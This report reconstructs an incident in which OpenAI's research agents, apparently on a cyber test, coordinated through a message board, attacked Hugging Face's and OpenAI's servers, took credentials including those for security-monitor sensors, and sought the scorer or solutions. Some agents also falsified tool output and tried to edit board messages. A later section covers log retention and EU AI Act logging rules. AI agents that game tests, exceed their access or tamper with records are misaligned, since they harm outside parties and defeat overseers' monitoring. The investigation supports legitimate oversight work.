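At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package server. This alert finally led OpenAI to Hugging Face, but it concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI considers that attack separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. Its list of key events contains no alert about the attack on Hugging Face itself, which had ended six days before the July 19 alert.

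From there, the responders reached Hugging Face in several steps:

1. They traced the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.
2. They found that an earlier run had stored a file on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to an account that the agents had used as storage.
3. Among the files from that account were Hugging Face credentials. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
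4. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion it had disclosed on July 16.
5. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

The credentials, the server name and the account served as linking identifiers, although nobody had created them for that purpose. A shared credential alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because two intruders can steal or find the same one. The matching server name and account made a coincidence very unlikely.

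Each company needed information from the other's records to make the connection. Hugging Face had the attackers' commands but no list of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI had the agents' sessions but no reason yet to search them for Hugging Face's credentials. The companies had been in touch on July 17, three days before the match, but only about whether OpenAI's customer data was affected. OpenAI's report does not say whether Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server by then.

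The length of the delays depends on when one starts counting. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on July 11. From then, the company took about two days to cut off their access, five to inform the public and nine to learn whose agents they were. At OpenAI, eleven and a half days passed between when the agents first reached the internet after the rebuild and the alert of July 19. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its likely role on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

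### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident from the agents' side. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, and what they could conclude changed with the records OpenAI gave them:

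| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80, then about 285 | Signs of steps in the intrusion | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5 and 6 | The same 285 | The same | Types of messages, agents' reasoning about ethics, approximate times |
| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 | Any run in the period that mentioned the board's address, plus the earlier set | How many agents took part, who wrote and read which messages, how the joint projects developed |

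The early selection could distort even simple counts. In transcripts chosen because they contain signs of an attack, nearly every agent will look like an attacker. Only the larger set could support the finding that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

To find out how much they were missing, Wijk and colleagues compared the transcripts with the message board, a separate record of the same activity. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only 3 of those in the set of 285 transcripts. That sample was tiny, but OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and found the writers of 25%, so the investigators had been working with a minority of the relevant activity.

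With the full set, the investigators traced 93 out of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and probably identified the agent behind another six. They concluded that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That estimate is slightly optimistic if it rests on this sample alone, because with one message in 100 unattributed, agents outside the set could still have produced up to about 5% of the activity. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

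OpenAI's copy of the board contained about 20 million files and directories, of which 1.2 million belonged to messages. Most of these 1.2 million entries were fragments, because agents had split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of entries. When reassembled, they came to just over 70,000 messages and files. Treating each of the 1.2 million entries as a separate message or file would have overstated the communication about seventeenfold.

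Short messages were also hard to understand without the sessions around them. The name "PHASEONE" appeared often on the board, and Wijk and colleagues at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others.

### Where one record explained another

In OpenAI's table, the first write to the new message board is at 16:01 on July 8. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the board first created a few directories just to test whether it could, and posted its first message around 23:00. The 16:01 entry was probably one of those tests. The server would record a test and a message as the same kind of event, and only the agent's session shows the difference.

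In another case, the server records showed more than the transcripts did. Wijk and colleagues knew from the transcripts that agents had obtained administrator credentials for the package server on July 13, but were not sure whether the agents ever used them. OpenAI's table shows that agents used them at 09:16 that day to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

The records also match on when the attack peaked. Hugging Face recovered more actions from July 11 than from any other day, and the agents' message traffic was also highest that day.

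### Gaps and false entries in the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the containers the agents ran in sometimes reset, which erased the latest part of the transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this removed the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent later found messages under its own name and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

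Other transcripts seem to stop too early. The investigators found one message on the board that an agent had apparently posted two hours after its transcript ended. Nobody could have noticed the missing activity from the transcript alone.

The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, with nothing for the actions in between. Wijk and colleagues looked for places where an agent had seen the real time, for example because it had asked the computer for the date. They estimated the rest by assuming that every entry took equally long. If an agent saw the time $t_a$ at entry $a$ and $t_b$ at entry $b$, then the estimate for an entry $k$ between them is:

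$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at entry 40 and 10:20 at entry 60. Spacing the entries evenly puts entry 50 at 10:10. But if one of the steps between entries 40 and 50 was a download that took 15 minutes, the true time would be about 10:17.

The method worked well where known times were close together. When the investigators hid one known time and estimated it from its neighbors, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of about 139,000 estimates were off by less than five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Errors are probably larger near the beginning and end of a transcript, which this test hardly covers. The estimated times are accurate enough to show which day a project began, but often too rough to show which of two agents acted first.

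The investigators found falsified tool output in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were all small in scale and easy to recognize, but they expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their search missed several cases. OpenAI's report states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two reports may be referring to different logs, but neither reconciles the two statements.

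Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because they had held administrator rights on the server by then. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to change or delete messages but found no successful attempt, and they consider significant alterations unlikely. However, they did not have the transcripts from July 19, when agents again gained control of the server. That day, agents also read credentials for the sensors of the OpenAI security monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

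### Three accounts of the motive

The companies and the outside investigators broadly agree on what the agents did. They disagree somewhat about why the agents did it, because they had different records.

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. OpenAI describes the attack in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the test would be scored. They had a language model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one reason allowed for each agent:

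| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. An agent that looked for earlier attempts may have wanted the answer or wanted to see how a successful attempt was scored. Recorded reasoning can be incomplete, but the investigators could not have settled the question from Hugging Face's servers either, because an agent that copied a private dataset would leave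 much the same trace there whichever motive it had.

The agents also acted on a false belief. They had worked out how to compute the answers the test required, but thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could learn, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the computed answers and passed. The transcripts showed this belief, but the investigators needed information about the test itself to discover that it was wrong.

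### What remained unknown

Nobody could read all this material because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart.

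GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They never saw it lie, but are not confident they would have noticed. Their finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, therefore deserves some caution. A second reading by a model from another company would have been a useful check.

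The investigators could request data from OpenAI, but they could not search its systems themselves or run the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from removals marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Even with the larger set of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues could not explain why so many agents stopped early on July 12, which weakened the attack. Agents had also exchanged files through outside services, which the copy of the message board did not include. The investigators believe these exchanges were a small minority, but had no complete record to check this against.

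Their assignment did not include the events after July 13, OpenAI's response to the early alerts, or whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. They do mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and they refer to a UK AI Security Institute incident report about unsanctioned behavior during cyber tests.

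## How long records are kept and what the law requires

OpenAI could trace its agents' message board back to April because it still had the records in July. If it had deleted all transcripts and server records after 30 days and suspended deletion on July 20, it would still have had records of the attack on Hugging Face. But it would have lost everything from before June 20, including the first messages on the board.

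### Why a record can be gone

Most logs have an expiry date. A record survives only if someone notices the problem and stops the deletion in time:

$$\text{time to notice} + \text{time to respond} < \text{retention period}$$

Finding logs can take longer than a company expects. In Help Net Security's interview *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, who handles complex cases at the security company LevelBlue, says some of her clients took three days to answer a request for logs, then reported that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. If the shop keeps its chats for 30 days and a customer complains on day 28, the chat will be deleted before a three-day search ends.

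Wityak's cases involve "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their company's approval. The first records to disappear are usually the firewall's entries about connections to AI services, which are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company. Some logs are limited by size instead of time, so new entries overwrite the oldest. An agent stuck in a loop could overwrite the entries that explain how it got stuck.

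Under a zero-retention contract, the model's provider does not store prompts and responses after answering. Companies with confidential data have good reason to want this. The terms depend on the provider, the product and the contract, so the shop would have to check its own agreement for exceptions. The shop's log may then be the only copy of what the model read and wrote. Nobody could compare it with the provider's copies, as Dai and colleagues did, and asking the provider to preserve its records would be pointless. The payment ledger would still exist, because it belongs to another company.

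Sometimes records are missing because nobody turned storage on. GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes a beta feature that reports on the agents running on GitLab's software development platform. Storage is off by default. GitLab can still stream the events in real time even then, so a live control could work and an investigator could still find no records the next day.

A customer that runs its own gateway for GitLab's AI requests also has to configure it to forward events, or the report stays empty. An empty report could mean that no agent ran, that storage was off, or that the gateway did not forward the events. A dated record of the settings would help distinguish these cases. Some automated jobs store only metadata, such as the status, times, model and tool names, even when storage is on.

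Redaction can remove more than the operator intended. If the shop's software replaces every card number with "[removed]", an investigator can't tell whether two refunds went to the same card. If the software instead replaced each card number with its own random code, and used the same code every time, the numbers would be hidden but the investigator could still match the refunds. The shop would have to protect the list that matches codes to cards, or delete it.

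### Sampling by event, transaction or session

Sampling means that an operator keeps only a share of its records. If the logging software keeps each event with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all ten events of the refund chat survive is:

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If it keeps or drops whole sessions instead, the chat is intact 90% of the time. Both methods keep 90% of events on average, so they cost about the same to store. The table also shows sampling by transaction, assuming that the software always keeps the customer's message and the agent's reply:

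| Unit sampled at 90% | Refund A intact (2 events) | Refund B intact (4 events) | Whole chat intact (10 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| Transaction | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Session | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The difference is much larger at lower rates. At 10%, session sampling keeps one chat in ten, while event sampling keeps all ten events of a chat for about one chat in ten billion.

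Partial records can also mislead. If the software drops event 6, the confirmation in event 7 looks like a late answer to the first refund request, unless it has a call identifier. If the software drops event 7, the provider seems never to have answered the second call, and a reader who doesn't know about the sampling might blame a crash. Session sampling avoids this confusion, but it leaves no record of the chats in the missing 10%.

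Sampling by trace is common in software monitoring, but a trace may cover only one turn of a conversation. If each of five turns has its own trace, a 90% rate leaves the whole conversation intact 59% of the time. The shop can avoid this by basing the decision on the session identifier:

1. Each service computes a number from 0 to 99 from the session identifier, using the same hash function.
2. It keeps the record if the number is below 90.
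3. Every other service with that identifier gets the same number and makes the same choice.

When a sub-agent has its own session, the sampling calculation must still use the main session's identifier, or the sub-agent's records may be dropped while the main agent's are kept. Sampling also has to happen before a record enters a hash chain, because removing it later would look like tampering.

Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare incidents. A shop that keeps a random 10% of its chats has a 10% chance of keeping the one with the double refund. It could instead hold each chat until it ends, then keep all those with a payment, an error or a blocked call and a random 10% of the rest. That rule would have kept the chat about order B. But it would miss most chats in which the agent gave false information without causing an error, and a complaint the next day would come too late to change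 which chats were kept. The shop should also record which rule selected each chat. Otherwise someone may mistake the error rate in the selected chats for the overall rate.

### The case for keeping less

A refund chat may contain an address, a bank detail or a medical reason for returning a product. EU data protection law generally allows companies to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. The chance that it might help a future investigation is a weak reason to keep every conversation for years. Keeping prompts and tool results for a long time also increases the amount of data that could be stolen.

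Cost is the more common reason for deleting logs. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports on a survey of 450 senior IT leaders at large companies. Half of the companies dropped or never collected an average of 86% of their logs. Two thirds of respondents thought their logging cost more than it was worth, and companies spent an average of close to $2.5 million a year on logging tools. Dynatrace, which carried out the survey, sells monitoring software and would benefit if companies worried about lost logs. The figures cover all kinds of logs, so they don't measure how much agent activity goes unrecorded.

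The teams that cut logs usually have to meet a spending target, while another team has to investigate break-ins. The same article points to a newer danger. Agents now read logs too, so an attacker could plant an entry that misleads them. Deleting old entries leaves less planted text for agents to read, but an attacker can still add new entries.

The usual compromise is to keep metadata longer than content, perhaps a year for metadata and 30 days for content. After day 30, the shop would still know when and how often its agent called the refund tool, and which model it used. It would no longer know what the customer asked for, whether the agent's reply was true, or whether the model had read a hidden instruction. It also couldn't rerun the original input, even if it had kept a hash of the deleted text.

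If the shop classifies all tool arguments as content and deletes them, it loses the amounts and order numbers too. These fields take up little space and reveal far less than the conversation, so there is a good case for keeping them with the metadata.

A fixed retention period can also delete the source of a note that an agent still uses. If the agent wrote its note about retrying after timeouts in March and followed it in June, the conversation that produced the note would be gone by then. The shop could keep the source of each note until 30 days after the agent can no longer read the note. It could also keep any chat with an unresolved payment for longer.

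Wityak advises companies that decide to delay addressing a risk to write down why, what protects them in the meantime, and when they will review it. In her view, a regulator is more likely to accept a reasoned decision than a risk that someone noted and then forgot. The same advice suits a company that chooses a short retention period.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification and the screening of job applicants. A shop's refund agent probably falls outside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of an online edition of the Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to detecting risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it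 after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", but it does not define an event or mention prompts, tool calls or transactions.

The rules are more specific for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face from camera footage in a database. The logs must contain at least four items:

| Required item | Closest unit in an agent's records |
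|---|---|
| Start and end date and time of each use | Session |
| The reference database for the search | Session or event |
| The input data that led to a match | Event, for matches only |
| The people who verified the result | Approval |

An investigator could use these items to examine a false match. They would be less useful when the system failed to recognize someone, because the list includes input data only for searches that found a match. The list also leaves out the system's version and the similarity score.

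Article 12 only requires systems to be capable of logging, while Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept. Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires them to keep logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. In both cases, the period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on personal data, can set a different one.

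Both duties cover only logs the company controls. If a third company hosts the model and has the fullest record, neither article clearly requires that company to keep its copy. The provider's instructions must, where relevant, explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Authorities can demand access to the logs a provider controls.

Providers must keep the technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system reaches the market. Three years after an incident, an investigator might therefore be able to read how the system was supposed to work but have no log of what it did.

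The Act requires deletion in one case. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect generally need authorization, within 48 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. They still have to document each use in the police file, so there should be a record of the search even after the data is deleted.

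None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
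| Products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Most systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A company could therefore put a recruitment agent on the market in November 2027 and stay outside the logging rules as long as it made no significant change to the design. Agents change often, so whether the agent stays outside the rules may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

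### What the standard and the Singapore guidance add

The European Union attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards. One standard that companies are waiting for is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. Its official designation now includes the year 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists the European version as "FprEN", the prefix for a final draft, and gives no publication date. The public summary of the standard's scope is a single sentence about common capabilities and requirements for logging events.

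According to VDE, the December 2025 draft calls for logging during normal operation, when automated monitoring checks the system, and when a person intervenes. For errors, it lists codes, messages, severity and effects. It also lists times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. An annex contains a sample data structure that companies can adapt.

This would work fairly well for the timeout on order B, which is an error followed by a retry. It is less clear what a log would need to contain if an agent followed a hidden instruction and every call succeeded. The draft supports long-term storage only for logs that a company needs for legal or regulatory purposes, so it leaves the retention period to other rules. A second draft, EN 18229-1, refers to this standard and is meant to help companies meet the AI Act's logging requirements.

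Guidance written for agents goes further. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* after a conference in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents includes auditability among its ten principles, under which developers should log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. That influence is difficult to record because measuring it usually requires rerunning the system as well as logging it.

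The report assigns developers the job of building the logging. The organizations that use an agent adapt that logging to their situation, protect the logs and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their records consistent. Users should also be able to inspect what an agent did for them. In the refund case, the customer might then have noticed two payments for order B before the bookkeeper did.

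Bengio and colleagues see regulators converging on a requirement for logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This goes further than Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires automatic recording but does not mention tamper evidence.

| Text | Legal force | What to record | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems in general | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Events relevant to three purposes | Generally at least six months |
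| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Binding from December 2027 | At least the four listed items | Generally at least six months |
| ISO/IEC 24970, as described by VDE | Voluntary | Errors and how the system handled them, times, components, users | As long as other rules require |
| Bengio and colleagues | Voluntary | Inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes, reasoning | No period given |

Only the biometric rule sets a legally binding minimum list of fields. The Singapore guidance has a longer list but does not specify whether "inputs" means the complete text the model received or only the user's message. For other high-risk agents, the provider has to decide how much detail suits the system's purpose. A provider that stored only metadata could argue that this was enough, and an authority might not test that argument until after an incident, when the missing text could not be recovered.
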